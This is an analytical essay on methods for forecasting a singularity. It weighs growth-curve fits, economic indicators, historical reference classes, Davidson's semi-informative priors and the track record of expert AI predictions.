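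Kremer also compared societies that lost contact with each other when the seas rose after the last ice age. Those that began with more people made faster technological progress. He had only a handful of societies to compare, but this is better evidence for his mechanism than another close fit to world population would be. If the production of ideas did not depend on population size, we would have less reason to expect the larger societies to progress faster.

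David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same approach to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He chose output over population because he thought it was a better measure of the capacity to innovate. To show how output can accelerate, he described an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology that produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. If technology could not grow in response to investment, this acceleration would disappear.

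Roodman fitted a statistical model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, growth can rise with output but is also subject to random shocks, like the Black Death. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In some, the economy took off thousands of years earlier than it did, and in others it had not taken off by 5000 CE. When the simulations started from actual 2019 output, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of ±16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a less extreme forecast from the same model, a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

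The model also gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never explodes. Roodman did not claim to be that certain. His simulations allow for random events and for errors in the fitted parameters, but not for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. For someone who thinks there is even a 5% chance of that, this uncertainty matters far more than the 1 in 10⁶⁹ figure.

Roodman found signs that the model's structure was wrong. Its predictions missed in the same direction several times in a row, which would not happen if the model were right. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions based only on earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than predicted.

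Roodman's output series depends on the earlier population data. Its figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so the early output figures mostly track population. The close fits found by von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

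Roodman concludes that the projection of infinite output is a sign that the model leaves something out. Innovations take time to spread, and this delay keeps output finite, although it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy depletes, output collapsed instead of exploding. In the abstract of his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he interprets the result as a tendency toward instability, with a wide range of credible futures. The data support this claim better than the much stronger claim that output will become infinite in 2047.

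That weaker claim may be compatible with the steadiness of modern growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, writes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but he thinks the demographic transition can explain both this steadiness and the earlier acceleration. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. These models do not predict acceleration after 1880, but they do predict it if extra output can once again produce extra people.

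Alexander suggests AI could do the equivalent by turning money into researchers. If so, the long acceleration of the past is some evidence about what might happen next, but poor evidence about when, because the speed of the historical loop depended on how fast people could have and raise children. A loop that ran on AI researchers would have a different speed, and a curve fitted to data since 10,000 BCE contains almost no information about that speed.

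### Looking for acceleration in economic statistics

A forecaster can also look for early signs of acceleration without extending the whole curve. The economist William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised for a journal in 2021). He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year and asked what would have to be happening before then.

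In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace workers with "information capital", such as computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, capital takes over a growing share of production as it improves. Growth then accelerates, because the economy can produce more capital but can't produce more workers in the same way. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of labour holds growth back. He derived six tests from this and applied them mainly to American data ending around 2015.

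| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s and a slowdown after 1970 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
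| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | A slow fall overall | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, especially in software and research | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | Some undercounting, but no broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that the singularity was about a century away or more. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought these results counted against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, the participant would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, which is still far from dismissing it.

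The tests are better at ruling out a singularity within a few years than one within a few decades. In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, so a singularity is certain, but growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. An economist who measured productivity early in that period could easily find nothing unusual. The estimate of a century is also questionable because it assumes today's trends will continue at a steady pace until the singularity, when growth is supposed to stop being steady.

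Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this approach every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and drops three, including the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio could fall instead of rise once each machine produces much more. If so, Nordhaus's negative result for that ratio was not evidence against a singularity.

In July 2026, six of the lab's 12 indicators were neutral, four gave "mild evidence" of a transformation and two gave "strong evidence". The lab saw no decisive evidence overall. The growth rates of output and productivity, the most direct signs of a transformation, were neutral. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* similarly estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average.

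The lab calls an indicator "strong evidence" when it reaches the 95th percentile of what the lab would expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, so the label does not imply a high likelihood ratio. The two indicators that reached it, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have continued to rise as they did before. If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to reach at least "mild" by chance. Six did, but several of them measure closely related things. Something has changed since 2010, and part of the change began before the recent advances in AI.

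### Kurzweil's curves and Modis's objections

Kurzweil uses a graph of computing speed, and his singularity does not depend on population or national output. He accepts the obvious objection that every technology eventually reaches its limits. Fisher and Severini explain that he expects each technology to follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. But each one helps people build its successor, and together they form "a cascade of S-curves" that keeps rising. Kurzweil extends this pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

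This answers the objection for the past, when new technologies did take over from old ones, but it can't show that the next one will arrive in time. Past replacements are some evidence that another will come, but the graph up to today would look the same if the current technology had no successor.

Kurzweil has no machine speeds to plot for the ages before computers, so he uses the dates of major milestones. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled his own list of such milestones, objected that the choice of milestones is subjective and that growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve.

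Bellina and colleagues show how convincing such lists can look. They took two published lists of milestones, such as the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the emergence of democracy, and calculated the rate of milestones in each list from the gaps between them. Hyperbolas fitted both rates well, and the fitted rate became infinite in 2029 for one list and in 2027 for the other.

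The choice of milestones alone could produce the same result. Suppose that a historian remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones, and lists milestones from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at about the time of writing. A historian with the same habit in the year 800 would have found a singularity around that year. Such lists should therefore give singularity dates soon after they were compiled, whether or not history is accelerating.

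The population date of 2026 does not clearly add support for 2027 and 2029, because Bellina and colleagues warn against equating the two patterns. The total population grows hyperbolically, whereas in the milestone data only the rate does, and the number of milestones grows much more slowly. Bellina and colleagues also point out that their model reaches infinity at a finite date only when time is continuous, not when it advances in steps of fixed length.

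### Why the early part of an S-curve hides its ceiling

Modis's point about S-curves applies to any growth curve, because a ceiling has almost no effect until growth gets close to it. The standard S-curve, called logistic growth, follows the equation

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is the size, k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The first term alone would give exponential growth. The second slows it down, but when A is 1% of K, it reduces the growth rate by only 1%.

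Two curves start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000. The unit of time is the period an exponential curve would need to double.

| Doubling periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

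After five doubling periods, the two curves with ceilings differ by about 3%, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. Von Foerster's data scattered around his curve by 7%, so the two would be hard to tell apart using data of that quality. By the time the difference is obvious, the lower curve has reached about half its ceiling.

Given this uncertainty, neither believers nor sceptics can use the early part of a curve to show whether growth will continue or soon stop. The sceptics are probably right that some limit exists, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous increase in capability. A plateau at a million times the present level would rule out an infinite singularity, but people living through the rise would hardly notice the difference.

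The strength of the evidence from a good fit depends on the alternative. If the world's population had always grown at a steady percentage rate, von Foerster's 24 estimates would have been extremely improbable, so they are strong evidence that growth accelerated over the two thousand years they cover. But the same estimates were just as probable if growth was going to accelerate until the 1960s and then slow down as if it was going to keep accelerating until 2026. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities was about 1, however closely the curve fitted, and only the growth rates of the following decades could distinguish between them.

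## Historical analogies and base rates

A forecaster can compare the singularity with a set of past cases instead of fitting one curve to all of history. The base rate is how often those cases turned out a given way. People using this method have reached opposite conclusions about the singularity because they have compared it with cases as different as failed prophecies, the invention of farming and the origin of life.

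### A record of failed prophecies

taw, a contributor to the reasoning forum LessWrong, argued that readers should dismiss belief in the singularity out of hand. According to Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, taw put the belief in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which taw said had a 0% success rate.

taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, defended this way of arguing. People are so bad at inside-view analysis, taw wrote, that even a fairly poor reference class is more reliable than the best inside view they can realistically produce. The discussion there was mostly about predictions of disaster. Some forecasters had expected overpopulation to cause shortages and wars, and others had expected falling oil production to kill over half of humanity. Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, replied that such forecasters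 often start from reasonable science, such as a growing population, and go wrong in the step from there to catastrophe. A forecaster could make the same mistake about the singularity by predicting AI progress correctly and then wrongly assuming that it must set off an explosion.

A third commenter objected that nobody would be alive to count a successful prediction of doom, so the record was bound to look like a string of failures. taw answered that disasters vary in size. If nuclear weapons had posed a serious threat of extinction, taw would have expected smaller nuclear wars every couple of years, with millions dead. The objection also covers only prophecies in which everybody dies, because survivors could have recorded the arrival of a new world.

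The figure of 0% is still too strong. If one such belief in a hundred were true, a sample of 100 would contain no true ones more than a third of the time. Taw also counted predictions rather than events. Farming and industry did bring new worlds, though apparently with little warning. The long list of false prophecies shows that people announce new worlds whether or not one is coming, so another announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The list can't justify lowering a credence to zero, because false prophecies don't make the event less likely.

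### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson built his reference class from transformations that had already happened. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled the value of world output since two million BC. He used 54 estimates, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from early population.

Hanson's first model adds together several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing quantity that starts out tiny has no visible effect for a long time, but eventually it overtakes the slower ones and the total grows at the faster rate. The model therefore produces long periods of steady growth with abrupt changes between them. With four such quantities, it missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Some of the model's advantage comes from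 its flexibility, since it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has about three.

One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried a second model, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He thinks this makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other. This model needed only three modes of economic growth and had an error of 1.7%. He added the growth of animal brains as a fourth, earlier mode.

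| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The last row looks odd because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years and industry is much older than 2020. Hanson's explanation is that the economy was still partway through a long, slow transition to the industrial rate.

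He then assumed the next speed-up would resemble one of the last three. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In his example, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040.

Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on which of his two models a forecaster uses. The first model fits almost as well and gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. People could probably keep up with an economy that doubles every four years, though such growth would be extraordinary. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow by a factor of about 67 million in a year.

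The dates vary even more. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did, it ends in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 under the first model, depending on which earlier mode is used for comparison. Under the second model, it ends in 1976, 1996 or 2072. Three of these seven dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson told general readers to expect a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times and a doubling time of a week to a month. Applied to the article's 15-year doubling time for today's economy, those speed-ups would give a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. Only the 6.3-year doubling time in his preferred model leads to roughly a week to a month, so the choice of model matters here too.

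Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth from 1900 to 2000. Output grew 37-fold. The first model came close, predicting 35-fold growth, while the second, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test did not require predicting a new growth mode. It therefore gives little support to the part of the method that predicts the next singularity.

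The early data are also poor. The figures for the hunting era depend largely on two population estimates, of about ten thousand people around two million BC and about half a million roughly a million years later. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's series, notes Hanson's complaints about the population estimates from before 10,000 BC, but says its own overall conclusions don't seem sensitive to them. Hanson's forecast is more sensitive to these estimates, because he uses the hunting era's doubling time to calculate two of his three speed-ups.

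Hanson, in *Testing My Growth Model*, admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor" and looks for support in archaeology. Many scholars used to believe that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago. His model instead predicts a smooth acceleration between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. He cites evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that people in Jordan were living in a surprisingly advanced settlement 20,000 years ago. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't help much in choosing between Hanson's growth modes and a single, continuously accelerating process, since both predict gradual change in that period. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that either could also explain why growth has been so much faster since the Industrial Revolution.

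In the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, a later version of his paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of failure at between a quarter and a half. That gives the series at least an even chance of continuing, which seems high for a pattern of three speed-ups taken from such uncertain data.

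### Reference class tennis

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two had argued over these comparisons since 2008. Yudkowsky thought farming was too small a change to belong on the list. He wrote that if he had to choose a class for self-improving AI, he would choose changes in how the world produces complex designs, and he named two earlier cases.

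One of Yudkowsky's two examples is the origin of life. For billions of years, a star that burned unusually long did nothing to make the next star burn longer, so nothing built on earlier successes. Then a molecule began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of those errors made the molecule better at copying itself, and natural selection began. Yudkowsky argues that no extrapolation from the earlier history of the universe could have predicted this. His other example is the arrival of human designers, who could do in an afternoon what evolution might never do. He would conclude that a forecaster who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

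He doesn't put much weight on this lesson and offers it mainly to illustrate what he calls reference class tennis, in which each side keeps answering the other's precedents with its own. He imagines how people would describe each outcome afterward. If a single AI suddenly took off, they would say it resembled the origin of life; if the whole economy sped up, they would say it resembled farming; and if nothing happened, they would say the idea had been like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Each reference class would look obviously right once the outcome was known, but the resemblance would have been just as visible beforehand and would not have helped anyone predict the outcome.

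A commenter under taw's post gave a simpler example, in which someone meets a bear. Most land mammals are harmless to people but most carnivorous predators are not, so the danger seems to depend on which class the bear is put in. taw joked that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, and proposed "animals bigger than me" as a better class. The commenters then argued about whether size or diet is the better guide, and one pointed out that hippopotamuses, which are herbivores, kill many people in Africa.

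Another commenter suggested using only the cases that belong to all of the proposed classes. This works for the bear, because there are many large, carnivorous land mammals and people know a lot about them, but the singularity has too few cases. The only event on both Hanson's list and Yudkowsky's is the arrival of humans. One case isn't enough to estimate a frequency, and requiring that machines drive the change would exclude even that one.

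Hanson's choice of precedent also shaped his view of whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start on the most powerful invention of the century and a plan for using it to improve its own tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

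Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart's tools fed too little of their output back into their own improvement. If he is right, Engelbart's failure was almost certain whether or not a self-improving AI could succeed, so the case has a likelihood ratio near 1. If Hanson is right about the thousands of small insights, the case is somewhat stronger evidence, because an AI project would need them too.

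### How to choose what counts as similar

Hanson denied that he was merely drawing analogies. He argued that any comparison uses an abstraction, which keeps some details of a thing and ignores the rest. In his example, working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length and the weight of its head, while judging whether it would look good on a wall requires its colour and texture. A mask with the same colour and texture is therefore a useful comparison for judging the hammer's looks but not its force, and neither kind of comparison is deeper in general.

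By this standard, the singularity can differ from farming in almost every way and still resemble it in the ways that determine growth. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth and innovation, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had developed many of his own, such as "optimization", and few other people had used them to explain anything. Hanson thought the better-tested abstractions deserved more trust.

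Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had settled most of the question when he put brains, farming, industry and AI in one category. He contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. A forecaster can note that other people who drank it died, or work out what the poison does to nerves and muscles, which would give the right answer even if nobody had ever drunk it. He argued that choosing a category for a new kind of event requires some reasoning about causes, because without it a forecaster can't know which similarities matter.

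Hanson's own article for IEEE Spectrum supports Yudkowsky on this point. Hanson writes that fire, writing, computers and plastics did not change the basic rate of growth, and that no single technology had much effect on world output between 1950 and 2003. If AI belongs with those inventions, the base rate for a new growth mode is tiny. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry because it could replace human labour, which earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries, whereas improving any one industry would affect only a small part of the economy. This reason is sensible, but it is a causal argument about AI and does not come from the historical record.

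Hanson's abstractions have a better record than Yudkowsky's, but that record comes mostly from economies where humans did the thinking. It is better evidence about how investment and innovation affect growth in such economies than about what happens when machines replace those humans.

### When a base rate works

A reliable base rate requires many past cases that resemble the next case as closely as they resemble one another, and that the forecaster picked by the same rule. The student essays that Yudkowsky compared to balls drawn from a barrel meet these conditions, but none of the reference classes that people have proposed for the singularity does.

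| Reference class | Number of cases | How alike the cases are | How well the singularity fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world (taw) | Many | Poorly matched, from religious prophecies to oil shortages | Well as a prophecy, badly as a technology |
| New growth modes (Hanson) | Three or four | Farming and industry are fairly close, brains much less so | Well only if machines replace most labour |
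| New ways of producing designs (Yudkowsky) | Two | Alike in one abstract respect | Well only if AI redesigns itself |
| Major inventions such as writing and plastics | Many | Fairly close, since people made and used them all | Well if AI remains a tool |
| Teams that build tools to improve their tools | One, Engelbart's | – | Disputed |

The largest reference classes are large because they include cases that may have little to do with AI, and the most relevant ones are too small to give a frequency. Hanson's class of shifts in economic growth is probably the best compromise. Farming and industry show that the world economy can start growing much faster and keep doing so, so a forecaster can't reject a singularity in that sense just because growth has been steady for a century. But two well-documented cases are too few to show how often such shifts happen or how large the next one will be.

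Hanson suggested testing which style of forecasting deserves more trust by collecting past disputes about the future, recording what each style of argument implied at the time, and checking which side was right. taw doubted that Yudkowsky's weak inside view would do better than chance. Yudkowsky himself had trouble thinking of a historical case in which this kind of causal reasoning had conflicted with trend extrapolation.

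### Counting years without success

A forecaster who distrusts all of these comparisons can start from the fact that people have tried for decades to build human-level AI and have not yet succeeded. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since received only yearly reports on the resources going into it and whether it had succeeded. By success he means building artificial general intelligence (AGI), one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

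He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who has watched N sunrises and knows nothing else about the sun adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, so after 64 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of at least one success from 2021 through 2036 is about 20%.

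Davidson thinks this is too high because of what Laplace's rule implies about 1956. With no trials behind it, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year. He therefore lets the forecaster choose a lower starting chance. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is

P = m/(b + n + m)

Here b measures how hard the task looked at the outset. After n failures, the chance of failing again next year is (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the year after that it is (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. When these chances are multiplied, everything cancels except (b + n)/(b + n + m), which is the chance of failing in all m years. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula for the chance of success.

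Before any trials, when n is 0, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first b years. Laplace's rule sets b = 1, so the chance is 50% in the first year. Davidson prefers b = 299, which gives a 50% chance within 299 years and a 1 in 300 chance in the first year.

There have been 70 years of failure since 1956 if the count runs to 2026. The formula then gives these chances of success in the following ten years:

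| Chance in the first year | b | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.9% |

The 70 years of failure lower the estimated chance of AGI in a single year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72 for someone who began with b = 1, but only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370 for someone who began with b = 299. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, a probability of AGI by then below about 5% has to come mainly from a belief that AGI would have looked centuries or millennia away before work on it began.

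To choose b, he has to go back to reference classes. These include ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. They lead him to a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table shows that the forecast changes about sixfold from one end of this range to the other, so the method reduces the effect of choosing a reference class but does not remove it.

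The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When each trial was a calendar year, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. It rose to 8% when each trial was a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and to 15% when it was a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so each year would contain more trials. Starting the count in 2000 with a high initial chance of success raised the three estimates to 12%, 25% and 28%. He weighted the versions by intuition, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

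Reviewers and readers disagreed with parts of this analysis. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout the text. One academic who reviewed Davidson's report was uncomfortable with using a single probability. A coin we know is fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of one half, although we understand the first much better. Davidson mixed several versions of the model partly to express this uncertainty, but the mixture still produces one number. Other reviewers thought the decimal place in 7.3% suggested more precision than the analysis could support.

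Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model as a series of yearly attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* replied that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, and called the method "useless". Nobody made a separate attempt at AGI in 1956 that might have succeeded, and each year's research builds on the last. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that a forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take, which is roughly what b expresses in years. He also tried models in which researchers must reach several goals in sequence. These lowered the probability for the first few decades but gave similar results for 2036.

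The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately leaves almost everything people know about AI out of the model. He presents his result as a starting point that other evidence can change. Someone who has watched AI systems improve over the past few years has much more evidence than the person who went into isolation in 1956, and so has no reason to keep the 8% estimate.

The model also covers only the arrival of human-level AI, the first step in Chalmers's argument. A forecaster could try to apply it to the intelligence explosion itself by counting the years in which AI systems have been capable enough to take over AI research. If there have been two such years without an explosion, the formula gives a 77% chance of one in the next ten years when b is 1, and a 3% chance when b is 299. With so few years of failure to count, the result depends almost entirely on the forecaster's starting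 guess.

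## Expert opinion and the record of past forecasts

A forecaster with no good way to choose a starting guess can borrow one from people who know more. AI researchers are the obvious candidates, and Fisher and Severini note that political leaders often defer to them. But a researcher who answers "2045" may be reporting on the state of the field, repeating colleagues, or reacting to the question's wording. The answer is evidence about the singularity only to the extent that the researcher would have said something else if the truth were different.

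### When experts judge well

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarise psychological research showing that some tasks suit expert judgement much better than others. Experts do well on problems that repeat, that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and that don't change while they study them. It also helps if they agree about what they are looking at. Feedback, preferably immediate, is one of the most important conditions, and performance drops sharply when experts rarely find out whether they were right.

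Predicting the year of human-level AI fails nearly all of these tests, because the event happens at most once and feedback may take decades. The only feature Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the forecaster's favour is that people expect such predictions to contain errors.

AI researchers get feedback on questions such as whether a new training method works. This makes them experts on today's systems, but that skill may not help them forecast dates. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". He was talking about whether AI will turn out well, but temperament could easily affect forecasts of timing too.

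Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Video game studios often announce release dates that are too early but seldom absurd. Insight depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, so mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who predicts that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's processing speed is treating the whole problem as grind, and needs to argue that no new ideas are necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this argument out.

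Researchers still disagree about whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 of them, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought it would. Another 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small and a media company chose it, so the exact percentages mean little. But if half the field thinks a necessary idea is missing, that half has no established method for the dates it gives.

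### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about twenty years. Of the 62 predictions the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) it attributes to non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing, a claim many people have since repeated.

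The paper's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date. The entry "expert authority" in that column seems to have meant that the date came from an expert's unexplained intuition or from a non-expert who relied on experts. That entry appears 62 times, leaving 33 others, and these match the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who cited researchers counted as an expert. Good and Kurzweil each appear in both groups.

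Grace counted only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, so the column does have something to do with expertise, but too little to support the original conclusion. Armstrong then compared the predictions again, using AI Impacts' division of the predictors by occupation:

| Predictors | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
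| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages for "everyone else" could come from as few as eight predictions. The differences also don't show that anyone had better information. Somebody who thinks general AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the first group's optimism may have come before their expertise, in which case it reflects how people choose jobs.

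Other findings in the paper did not depend on the mislabelled column. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. There is better support for the idea that people tend to say "about twenty years", since every group in the table except "everyone else" favoured 10 to 25 years.

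Armstrong and Sotala were also struck that 15 predictions that had already failed had the same pattern as the rest. Part of the resemblance is unavoidable, because only short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. A prediction from 1970, for example, must have put AI less than 42 years away. But the failures show that people were already saying "twenty years" decades ago. If researchers give that answer in every decade, hearing it again has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

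### Scoring the early dates

The dates of a few famous forecasts have passed or nearly passed. In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass his test of humanlike conversation 30% of the time, and none did. No ultraintelligent machine appeared in the twentieth century either, but Good had written only that one was more probable than not. Suppose that Good meant 60% and that a sceptical colleague would have said 20%. Good would then have given a 40% chance to a century without the machine, and the colleague 80%, so the outcome favours the colleague by only 2 to 1.

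Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open, but the years that have already passed without a singularity are evidence against his forecast. Suppose he gave a 5% chance to a singularity before 2005, a 5% chance to one after 2030 or never, and spread the other 90% evenly over the 25 years between. He would then have given about a 19% chance to reaching 2026 without a singularity. A rival who gave a singularity only a 10% chance by 2026 would have given that outcome a 90% chance. The absence of a singularity so far therefore favours the rival's forecast by between 4 and 5 to 1.

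Yet someone who kept to Vinge's original distribution would now put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 74%, because most of the remaining probability falls before then. A forecast can become less credible every year while still implying that the event is near. Anyone who uses Vinge's dates today has to adjust both for the years that have passed without a singularity and for the forecast's lower credibility.

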